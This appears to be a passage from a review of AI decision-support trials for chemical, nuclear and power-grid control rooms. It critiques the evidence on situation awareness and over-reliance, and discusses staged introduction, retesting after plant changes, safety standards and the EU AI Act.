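That comparison still has flaws. Amazu and colleagues timed the questions differently for the groups with and without advice, and someone who answers two minutes into an upset has had less time to watch the tank than someone who answers after twelve. The earlier questions may also have helped the group without advice, since asking people which alarm to check first, and why, makes them think about the plant. The researchers who asked the questions must also have known which group each person was in, which could have influenced the scores.

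The test would be fairer if both groups answered the same questions at the same stage of the upset and the scorer did not know which group each answer came from. One question should be about something the suggestion box does not mention, such as whether the tank's pressure is consistent with its nitrogen flow.

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten SART ratings. The smallest p-values, 0.19 and 0.10, were for how unstable the situation seemed. The SART and SPAM results could mean that people with advice understood less without realizing it. This would be dangerous because they would see no reason to check the advice. But the same results could appear if both groups understood the plant equally well and the different questions and timing lowered the SPAM scores.

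### Two opposite claims about awareness

Abbas and colleagues analysed data from the same two groups and report contradictory results. They state in the abstract and conclusion of their preprint that the system increased situation awareness, but in the analysis and discussion they report that participants with the system had lower awareness.

In the abstract of the journal version, Abbas and colleagues still claim an increase in situation awareness, but they warn of reduced awareness and over-reliance in the introduction and again report lower scores when they compare the groups. They also present physiological and eye-tracking data as signs of reduced awareness, whereas in the preprint they relied on the questionnaires. The questionnaires are better evidence, because pupil size does not show what a person knows about the state of a tank.

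The evidence supports a decrease in situation awareness with advice better than it supports an increase. SPAM scores were significantly lower with advice, and SART scores did not differ significantly. No comparison between the groups in either version shows an increase.

The claim that situation awareness increased may just repeat the study's aims. In the preprint's abstract, Abbas and colleagues write that the system is meant to improve situation awareness, then report an improvement in similar words. They may also have been thinking of a result within the advice group, where people who followed the agent's values more closely had higher SPAM scores. That result compares users of the system with one another, so it cannot show that the system raised awareness.

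A mistake in the SART formula is another possible cause. Both versions define understanding as demand minus supply, which is not how SART works. If the researchers calculated the score that way, a lower value would mean that people had more attention to spare, and the researchers could have reported it as an improvement. They cite SART in the preprint's conclusion as evidence that awareness increased. Anyone could check this by recalculating the scores from the published dataset.

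### Where people looked

Eye tracking showed that the suggestion box changed where people looked. Abbas and colleagues combined gaze data from 17 participants into heat maps. During the critical alarm, participants with advice looked more at the suggestion, the exact value and the controls, and less at the full procedures, than those without it.

Some of this change was inevitable because only one group had a suggestion box. In that group, some people looked only at the suggested steps, while others also looked at the agent's value. Some combined the suggestions with the full procedures, and others ignored the box.

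A heat map adds up attention over time, so it cannot show whether someone checked the pressure before or after changing the nitrogen flow. The researchers already have the original recordings, which could show this. For each suggestion, they could see whether the participant looked at the relevant reading before accepting it, which would be a direct measure of checking.

### Following the agent's value

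Abbas and colleagues found that, in the group with advice, people whose settings were closer to the agent's values recovered faster, accepted more suggestions and rated the system as more helpful. They also had higher SPAM scores, which seems to conflict with the idea that relying on the system reduces awareness.

But the SPAM questions for this group were partly about the suggestion. Someone who read the box carefully would be better able to copy its value and describe it to a researcher. The gap and the SPAM score would then be related even if people learned nothing about the plant from reading the box.

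Differences in ability could have the same effect. Suppose half the participants are quick learners, who stay within 0.5 m³/h of the agent's value and score 4 on SPAM, while the rest are 1.5 m³/h away and score 3. These invented figures produce a strong correlation, even if following the agent improved nobody's understanding. To separate ability from the effect of the value, the researchers would have to randomly choose who sees it.

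The correlations are also uncertain because the group was small. With the 23 people in Abbas and colleagues' comparison of settings, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. They reported only correlations stronger than 0.4, which makes these look more reliable than they are, because chance makes some weak relationships appear strong.

Correlations that combine both groups can also arise solely from differences between the groups. Abbas and colleagues found that people with more alarms had higher SPAM scores, but the extra alarms are unlikely to have improved their understanding of the plant. The group without advice had both more alarms and higher scores, which could be enough to produce the correlation.

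The same problem affects their factor analysis, a method for finding sets of measures that vary together. It grouped SPAM with recovery time, number of alarms, pupil size and pulse, and the researchers labelled the set "situational awareness and performance". The measures may have been grouped only because most of them differed between people with and without advice.

In the journal version, Abbas and colleagues lowered their significance threshold to 0.0019, which corresponds to about 26 tests. The significant correlations they discuss involve recovery, reaction time, alarms, workload and trust, but not SPAM. Even this stricter threshold may be too lenient, because as few as 26 measures form 325 pairs. They also describe their test as a two-sample t-test, which compares averages and cannot show whether two measures rise and fall together.

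### What single participants can show

Abbas and colleagues compared three pairs of participants within the advice group. In each pair, the person who used the agent's exact value had higher situation awareness.

These three pairs are weak evidence that the exact value helps. If either member of a pair were equally likely to score higher, the person who used the exact value would score higher in all three pairs one time in eight. The researchers also chose the pairs after the experiment. Someone who felt confident may have had time to look at the exact value because they already understood the fault.

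The comparisons are more useful for showing why trust differs from use. Participant 30 relied on the full procedures instead of following the AI's advice and failed, but rated trust in the AI higher than participant 32, who had used it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that participant 30 believed the advice would have led to a better result. Participant 30 may also have trusted the system because they had never depended on it and so had no bad experience with it.

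### Trust and over-reliance

Participants rated their trust in the system after finishing all three scenarios. Those who reported higher trust had reacted faster and had lower skin conductance and a slower pulse. Trust may have helped them act quickly and stay calm, but they may also have rated the system highly because their scenarios went well. Asking about trust before each scenario would make it easier to tell which came first.

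In the preprint, Abbas and colleagues summarize the relationships between ratings of support, workload and awareness as proportions, with more support going with less workload and more awareness. They conclude that support should benefit every operator. That may be a sensible aim, but someone who found the upset easy could rate all three favourably even if the support made no difference.

Participants who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions opened more mimics and looked at each point for longer. This suggests that some of those given advice checked it rather than following it blindly, but it does not show that they would have caught a mistake.

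The comparison of all four groups says little about reliance. The researchers collected NASA-TLX, SART and SPAM data from everyone, but Amazu and colleagues report only how helpful people found the tools and leave workload and awareness to later analysis. It therefore does not show whether colour-coded alarms or procedures on a screen changed either one. The average ratings of the procedures were:

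| Group | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, plain alarms | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper procedures, colour-coded alarms | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| Screen procedures, colour-coded alarms | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| The same, with AI advice | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

The description of the questions gives a scale of 1 to 5, but the results section gives 1 to 7. Adding AI advice to screen procedures did not significantly change the ratings in any scenario.

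Amazu and colleagues infer from the high rating in the first scenario that people with advice still relied on the procedures, and from the later decline that they shifted towards the AI. But the ratings also fell sharply in the third scenario in the groups that had no AI, probably because the scenario was harder. Some people with advice did not use the screen procedures, so their ratings cannot show how much they relied on the procedures. The number of procedures they opened would be a better measure.

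Colour-coded alarms had a clearer effect. In the first scenario, people using paper procedures rated the support for telling alarm priorities apart at 4.38 with colours and 2.81 without. This is unsurprising because the group without colours was rating a feature it did not have. The difference shows that people noticed the colours, but not that they reduced workload or improved understanding.

None of these results demonstrates over-reliance, which means following advice without checking it as much as its errors would require. Lower SPAM scores and less attention to procedures could be signs of over-reliance, but they could also occur when an operator sensibly uses good advice to save time. Distinguishing the two would require a trial with deliberately wrong advice.

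Suppose 20% of participants without advice keep adjusting the wrong nitrogen valve for more than two minutes. If 60% do so when the box wrongly recommends that valve, the advice has misled about 40% of participants. If the figure is still 20%, participants either noticed that the advice was wrong or would have made the same mistake without it. Recording where they looked would help to distinguish these possibilities.

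### Using the system only under time pressure

Mietkiewicz and colleagues would reserve the system mainly for upsets that leave operators too little time to follow the full procedures. In their preprint, Abbas and colleagues similarly see AI as useful in emergencies when operators also have the right knowledge and training.

The recommendation makes sense if advice saves time but reduces awareness. The faster first actions in the nitrogen scenarios support the claim about time, and the SPAM scores give some support to the claim about awareness. However, the researchers did not test whether this trade-off changes with the deadline. Every group had the same time limits, and ratings of time pressure were similar with and without advice.

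The reactor scenario also shows that factors other than time pressure matter. Participants had to prevent overheating during an alarm flood, the kind of situation where the recommendation would favour using the system, yet here the advice group became less accurate and its workload rose. The suggestion box may be better suited to an urgent upset with one clear adjustment than to one with a value that keeps changing.

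Wrong advice is also harder to correct in an urgent upset. The following invented failure rates show how this affects the recommendation:

| Time available | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| Long | 5% | 4% | 20% |

When operators have little time, the system reduces failures as long as less than about 38% of its advice is wrong. The limit is only about 6% when they have plenty of time, because they already do well without advice. In this example, the researchers' recommendation is right even though wrong advice does more damage when time is short. If operators without advice failed in 20% of urgent upsets instead of 40%, the 38% limit would fall to about 8%.

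The simulated tank is a simple way to test the recommendation. Without nitrogen, the operator has about seven minutes with a tank holding 10 m³ of gas and about 70 minutes with one holding 100 m³. Researchers could use the same fault and controls in both tanks, with and without the suggestion box, and compare how often people entered the correct flow in time and how well they answered identical questions about the plant.

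If each person handled only one upset, such a trial would need about four times as many people to show that the effect of advice depends on the deadline as to show an overall effect of the same size. It would need fewer people if everyone handled both tanks, in varied order.

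## Judging whether the results carry over to a working plant

The participants in the formaldehyde trial were mostly students, and they used a simulator whose tank equations were already in the influence diagram. A working plant has trained operators, ageing equipment and faults missing from the model. Trials in other control rooms give some evidence of how people respond to advice, but each plant would still have to test the models on its own equipment.

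### Trials in nuclear and power grid control rooms

Nuclear plants have a separate procedure for each kind of abnormal event, so much of the work in an upset is choosing the right one. Hsieh and colleagues' rule-based aid, which cut students' errors and decision time by 25%, made that choice easier by combining the unusual symptoms and identifying the most suitable procedure. Hsieh's 2010 thesis, *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, describes this method. A related 2012 paper from the same team, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, also reports easier diagnosis and fewer errors.

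In *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses*, Kang and Lee (2022) proposed replacing the first emergency procedure. After a reactor shuts down, that procedure has the operator check 71 devices and instruments in order. Their system, EGIS, checks them all at once and lists only the tasks that need action. In four simulated accidents, the number of tasks fell from 71 to between zero and three. For example, when one of the pumps that inject cooling water failed, the only task left was to start another pump.

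Those four cases had no participants. Kang and Lee (2024), in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, then tested EGIS with 17 nuclear engineering students:

| Measure | Paper procedures (9 people) | EGIS (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the initial response | 15 min 21 s | 2 min 47 s |
| Tasks omitted | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 2 | 0 |
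| Workload, on the Modified Cooper–Harper scale | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The time saved is far larger than in the formaldehyde trial because EGIS removed most of the checking. EGIS also had a weaker baseline. Kang and Lee had planned in 2022 to compare it with computerized procedures, but the trial used paper, so part of the gain may come simply from having the information on one screen. The CISC researchers compared their advice with procedures that were already on a screen.

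There were too few errors to conclude much from them. If the two wrong diagnoses had been equally likely to come from any of the 17 students, both would have come from the paper group about 26% of the time.

A test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States had a less favourable result. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend changes that should keep a power grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, 2022). He solved seven problems on a simulated grid, both with and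 without ACAT.

He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven. Excluding repeat attempts, he averaged 467 seconds with ACAT and 485 without it, but the first average counts a problem he solved from memory as zero seconds. Without that problem, he averaged 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time, and in any case, one person's results could not show how other operators would do.

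The study is more useful for its account of why an expert rejected the advice. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. ACAT also too readily recommended cutting off customers' power. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the expert solved every problem without it.

In one problem, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures, even though its advice may have been good. With ACAT, his score for the size of the changes he made to the grid fell from 369 to 182 (lower is better), but he took almost twice as long. He had already seen the problem once, and a repeat without ACAT scored 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

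*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports further experiments with operations engineering staff. On a similar score, staff with the recommender did at least as well as staff without it in 57% of scenarios and worse in the other 43%. Staff with the recommender beat the recommender alone in 83% of scenarios, so on this measure they improved its solutions more reliably than it improved theirs.

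### Which findings recur

Advice saved time when it replaced other work. EGIS replaced a long series of readings, and the suggestion box in the nitrogen scenarios replaced a search through procedures. Advice that added something to check took extra time, as it did for the ACAT participant, who kept his usual method and also had to interpret the recommendation.

The formaldehyde trial had the same problem. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that participants who followed the advice and the full procedure together were sometimes confused by apparent conflicts between them. When this happened, they stopped using the advice. Others did not immediately notice a suggestion, or skipped a crucial step in it. A better diagnosis would not correct these faults, because they come from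 how the advice is presented.

The evidence on situation awareness is less consistent. EGIS users gave significantly better ratings on two items of the SART questionnaire, while the formaldehyde participants did worse with advice on questions answered aloud. EGIS users also worried that the system would reduce their overall awareness. Kang and Lee consider reduced awareness acceptable in the first minutes of an emergency if the diagnosis is reliable, but a serious problem later, when operators have to weigh the remaining time and the condition of the equipment.

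Workload fell with both nuclear aids. Workload ratings in the formaldehyde study showed no clear overall change. The ACAT participant's ratings hardly differed, although his heart rate suggested more effort with the tool in several problems.

The systems also do different jobs. Hsieh and colleagues' aid chose a procedure, EGIS listed tasks and diagnosed the accident, and ACAT proposed changes across a whole grid. None of them tested a value from a deep reinforcement learning agent within a range from an influence diagram. The other trials therefore support giving operators a quick diagnosis and a short list of actions, but they don't support the exact value of 5.6 m³/h.

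Professionals also may not use the advice as much as students did. The ACAT participant preferred procedures and his own experience to the advice, and Abbas and colleagues found the same tendency among the formaldehyde participants who knew the industry better. Suppose advice saves 200 seconds whenever someone follows it. If 80% of students and 30% of professionals follow it, the average saving is 160 seconds for students and 60 for professionals. However, bad advice would also mislead fewer professionals.

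One way to test whether the results carry over to a working plant is to give students and operators the same upsets. Yang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Human performance analysis depending on operator expertise*, did this in nuclear research, comparing the two groups on a simple and a more complex simulator. A chemical company could do the same with ten operators and ten recent graduates. If the operators already diagnose the nitrogen faults in 30 seconds, the decision support can save them little time.

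### Why the system is hard to extend to a whole plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged an influence diagram of the whole process infeasible for the reactor scenario, so they built a partial model. Two obstacles to using this approach in a working plant are the size of the probability tables and the partial model's omission of how its advice would affect the rest of the plant.

When the nitrogen supply fails, for instance, the tank diagram recommends slowing the methanol pump. Less methanol then reaches the reactor, which changes the heat released there and, unless the air flow changes too, the ratio of methanol to air. The tank diagram does not cover the reactor, so its expected utility calculation leaves out these effects, and it could recommend a setting that protects the tank but creates a problem two sections downstream.

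Faults can also occur together. A plant with 40 possible faults has 780 pairs, and the right response to a pair may differ from the two separate responses combined. Engineers can run all 780 cases on a fast simulator, but they cannot test them all with people, because one attempt at each pair would take 195 hours at 15 minutes per attempt.

Mussi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is also difficult to scale to large networks such as power grids, where the number of possible actions grows with the size of the system. The CISC group avoided this by training a separate agent for each type of fault, but covering another type may then require training and testing another agent.

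EGIS covers more equipment by being less precise. It can show that a failed pump threatens core cooling, but it could not choose between nitrogen flows of 5 and 6 m³/h. It divides the nuclear plant into six safety functions, such as cooling the core, and examines them in parallel. One function has 29 parameters. Rules select the necessary tasks, and a diagram of mass and energy flows shows which functions a failure will affect. The diagram does not represent time, so Kang and Lee needed separate models for slow-developing risks, such as a falling water level in a storage tank.

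A chemical plant could combine a broad, qualitative model that shows which sections an upset affects with detailed influence diagrams for the few faults where the operator needs a numerical setting. Before showing a setting from one diagram, the system would check how it would affect neighbouring sections. For the methanol pump, the system would calculate the new flow into the reactor and withhold the advice if that flow fell outside a safe range.

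Operators might see the detailed advice very rarely. If a plant has 50 upsets a year and the influence diagrams cover 10% of them, that is five upsets a year, or an average of one for each of five shift crews. Operators would need regular simulator sessions to stay familiar with the advice, and the company would have to decide whether such infrequent use justified the cost of maintaining the models.

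### What to retest after a change

A plant changes after the models are finished. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested a version of ACAT trained on a single grid with a fixed layout, so a new line or substation would take it outside its training. The equivalent changes in the formaldehyde plant would affect different parts of the system:

| Change | What to rebuild | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New pump or valve | Simulator, probability tables and agents | Pressure forecasts and recovery from upsets |
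| New set point or alarm limit | Safe bands, intervals and the agents' reward | Whether the recommended range still contains good settings |
| New sensor | Intervals and assumptions about its errors | Diagnosis when the sensor sticks or drifts |
| New procedure | Short instructions in the suggestion box | Whether the box and the procedure agree at every step |
| New screen layout | Nothing in the models | Whether operators notice the advice and use the right controls |

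Replacing a single part can make the agent's recommendations inadequate. Suppose maintenance staff install a methanol pump that moves 5 m³/h at the power setting where the old one moved 4. In a tank with 10 m³ of gas at 100,000 Pa, the agent's recommended nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h would take about 13 minutes to restore normal pressure instead of five. A flow of 4.5 m³/h, still within the recommended range, would no longer stop the pressure from falling.

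The diagram might not reveal the error. If the nitrogen stopped at 101,300 Pa, the pressure would fall by about 840 Pa in the first minute with the new pump and 670 Pa with the old one. The diagram's safe band covers 1,400 Pa, so both results could fall in the same interval. Comparing the measured pressure with the gas equation would show the 170 Pa difference. With 100 m³ of gas, the difference would be only about 17 Pa after a minute, so engineers would need to compare the values over a longer period.

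Changes to the screen need their own tests because an operator can click the wrong button even when the recommendation is correct. During the formaldehyde trial, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a mimic; both buttons were blue. Kang and Lee likewise plan to correct colours that differ between EGIS and its simulator.

How much to retest after a change should depend on which recommendations the change can affect. New wording in one procedure may need only a review and a few simulator runs. A new pump affects the forecasts, the range and the agents, so the company should withdraw the advice for that section of the plant until the rebuilt models have passed the same tests as the originals.

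### An order of introduction

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, name three barriers to using AI diagnosis in a real plant. The models may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, faulty instruments can give them false readings, and a simulator never matches the plant exactly. Cho and Lee describe building trust as a long-term effort that must be done in steps.

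For the formaldehyde system, the steps could look like this. The figures are examples, and a company would set its own from its hazard analysis:

| Stage | Test for moving on |
|---|---|
| Replay of past upsets | The system names the right fault in 90% of the upsets it covers and reports an unknown fault in 90% of the others |
| Training simulator | Operators cross fewer limits with correct advice than with procedures alone, and wrong advice causes no violations in 40 runs |
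| Silent running | No more than one false diagnosis a week for three months, with pressure forecasts within 100 Pa 95% of the time |
| Advice in limited cases | Plant engineers judge at least 95% of the advice sound, and operators catch every dangerous error |
| Action after approval | The agent stays within fixed limits in every simulator test, and operators regain control in time whenever it fails |

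#### Replay of past upsets

Engineers feed the system recorded readings from upsets that they did not use to build it, then compare its diagnosis with the cause that the maintenance team found. It is equally important to test upsets whose causes the model does not include. For example, if a leaking pipe lowers the tank pressure, the system should report an unknown fault instead of diagnosing a nitrogen valve failure.

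Replay is weaker evidence for the recommended settings, because the recording shows only what happened under the operator's settings. If the operator set 4.8 m³/h and the agent would have set 5.6, the recording can't show what would have happened at 5.6. To compare them, the engineers would have to start a simulator from the recorded state and run both settings.

They should then deliberately corrupt the recordings by freezing the flow reading, making the pressure reading drift by 50 Pa a minute, or delaying all the data by 30 seconds. To pass, the system has to withhold its exact number when the readings contradict one another.

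#### Training simulator

The plant's own operators should take part in the test, using the screens they use at work. The advice would be correct in most upsets. The rest would involve faults such as a wrong diagnosis, a correct diagnosis with an incorrect number, a stuck sensor, or a suggestion box that freezes or goes blank halfway through. The last case would show whether operators can return to the full procedure without losing too much time.

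The researchers should also compare what operators decide with what they enter. In one ACAT problem, the participant found a complete solution on a practice console, but when he applied it to the simulated grid, he left out a step he thought was unnecessary, and the grid went outside its limits. An operator could similarly switch the nitrogen valve to manual and forget to change the flow.

Few plants have enough operators for a large trial. If 20 operators each face wrong advice twice and nobody lets the plant cross a limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher still, because this calculation treats the 40 runs as independent, and two runs by the same person may not be. This result may justify a limited trial in the plant with automatic protection in place, but it does not show that operators will always catch mistakes.

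A simulated operator could reveal some problems earlier. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, built one for a small chemical process with 11 variables. Over 426 trials, its eye movements resembled those of ten people who had completed 110 similar tasks. Such a simulation could show whether an operator has time to read an instruction and reach the right control before a two-minute deadline. Real operators would still have to take the tests with wrong advice, because similar eye movements don't show that the simulation would trust bad advice as a person would.

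#### Silent running

The system now receives live data, but operators do not see its output. This is a good way to test for false alarms. A system that checks the plant every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so a false diagnosis in one check per thousand would produce about nine a day, enough that operators would soon ignore the system.

A company can learn much less about rare faults from silent running. To show with 95% confidence that the system gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of upsets, it would need about 300 upsets without a dangerous error. At five relevant upsets a year, that would take 60 years. The company therefore has to get most of this evidence from simulator tests and use the live data to judge how far to trust the simulator.

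When the system's recommendation differs from the operator's choice, engineers should review the case without knowing which action came from which. Otherwise, they may assume the operator was right just because the plant recovered.

#### Advice in limited cases

The failed nitrogen controller is a sensible place to start because the operator makes one main adjustment and can soon see its effect. The system should give advice only when every reading lies within its training range and no sensor appears faulty.

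Cho and Lee's interface shows the operator the most likely condition rather than a single confirmed diagnosis, and the operator can open a list of alternatives with a confidence level for each. It also shows the reasons for the diagnosis, possible sensor faults and the time left before an automatic shutdown. A similar display for the tank could list both nitrogen faults, so the operator would know to watch the pressure after changing the flow.

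The company needs rules for when to stop as well as when to proceed. If even one dangerous recommendation reaches an operator, the company should suspend advice for that fault until engineers find the cause, even if the operator rejected the recommendation.

#### Action after approval

At this stage, the operator approves a limited task, such as controlling the reactor's cooling water, and then supervises the agent. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, call this a move from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop", where the system can work on its own but a person can intervene.

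Tests in which the agent only shows good advice on a screen are not sufficient once its settings take effect without the operator checking each one. Engineers should also cut the connection to the agent, freeze a temperature sensor and make the cooling valve respond slowly, all during an alarm flood. In each case, a separate controller has to keep the cooling water within its limits. The operator then takes over, and the engineers check whether the reactor stays safe during the handover.

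### Standards for process safety and alarms

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. These systems bring a plant to a safe state automatically, for example by closing a valve when the pressure crosses a limit. The standard applies to the companies that design, install, operate and maintain them. An adviser whose suggestions an operator carries out is not such a system, and a company cannot use it to replace one.

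The adviser can still affect the safety case. Companies often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. IEC 61511 allows them to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for layers that run in the ordinary control system. If a tank would otherwise fail once in 20 years, the company can claim no better than once in 200 years, however well the adviser performed in trials. If an agent adjusts the cooling water directly, the hazard analysis must also include the agent as a possible cause of overheating.

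IEC 62682 covers alarm management, from choosing a plant's alarms to reviewing them after changes. It defines an alarm by its purpose, which is to alert the operator to a problem that requires a timely response. A blinking box that names a failed valve serves that purpose, so the company should treat each type of suggestion like an alarm, document its cause, consequence, response and priority, and count it toward the number of alarms an operator receives.

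Guidance on AI is less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can only influence one indirectly, and AI that is fully separated from it. The formaldehyde adviser belongs in the second group, because bad advice could push the plant towards an automatic shutdown. The report sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have also worked on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

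None of these documents is a law, though regulators may treat the established standards as good practice. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must comply with the EU's Seveso Directive, which requires a procedure for managing changes. Installing the adviser or retraining its agents would be such a change.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. One of the two main ways an AI system can fall into this category is by being used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool like ACAT could qualify if a European grid operator used it as a safety component. Chemical production is not on the list, so an AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant would not be high-risk on this ground.

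The other way is to be a product that EU product law covers and that requires an outside assessment, or to be a safety component of one. The relevant laws include those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Advisory software on a separate screen probably falls outside this group. This could change if a supplier sold it as part of a tank's protective equipment, so the company should agree on the intended use with the supplier in writing.

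Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates the performance and behaviour of workers. A hidden Markov model that predicts when an operator will fail, and reports a struggling operator to a supervisor, could come under this heading even if the system that advises the operator does not. A company that wants only the nitrogen advice could avoid the problem by leaving out the prediction model.

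A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Human oversight is one of these duties, as Lazaros and colleagues note. Under Article 14, the supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, ignore or override the output, and stop the system. The company using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

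These requirements make sense for the formaldehyde adviser even where the law does not impose them. The published suggestion box lets operators ignore the advice, but it does not show them how likely the diagnosis is or whether the agent's number failed the interval check. An operator who has never practised with wrong advice would also struggle to know when to override the adviser.
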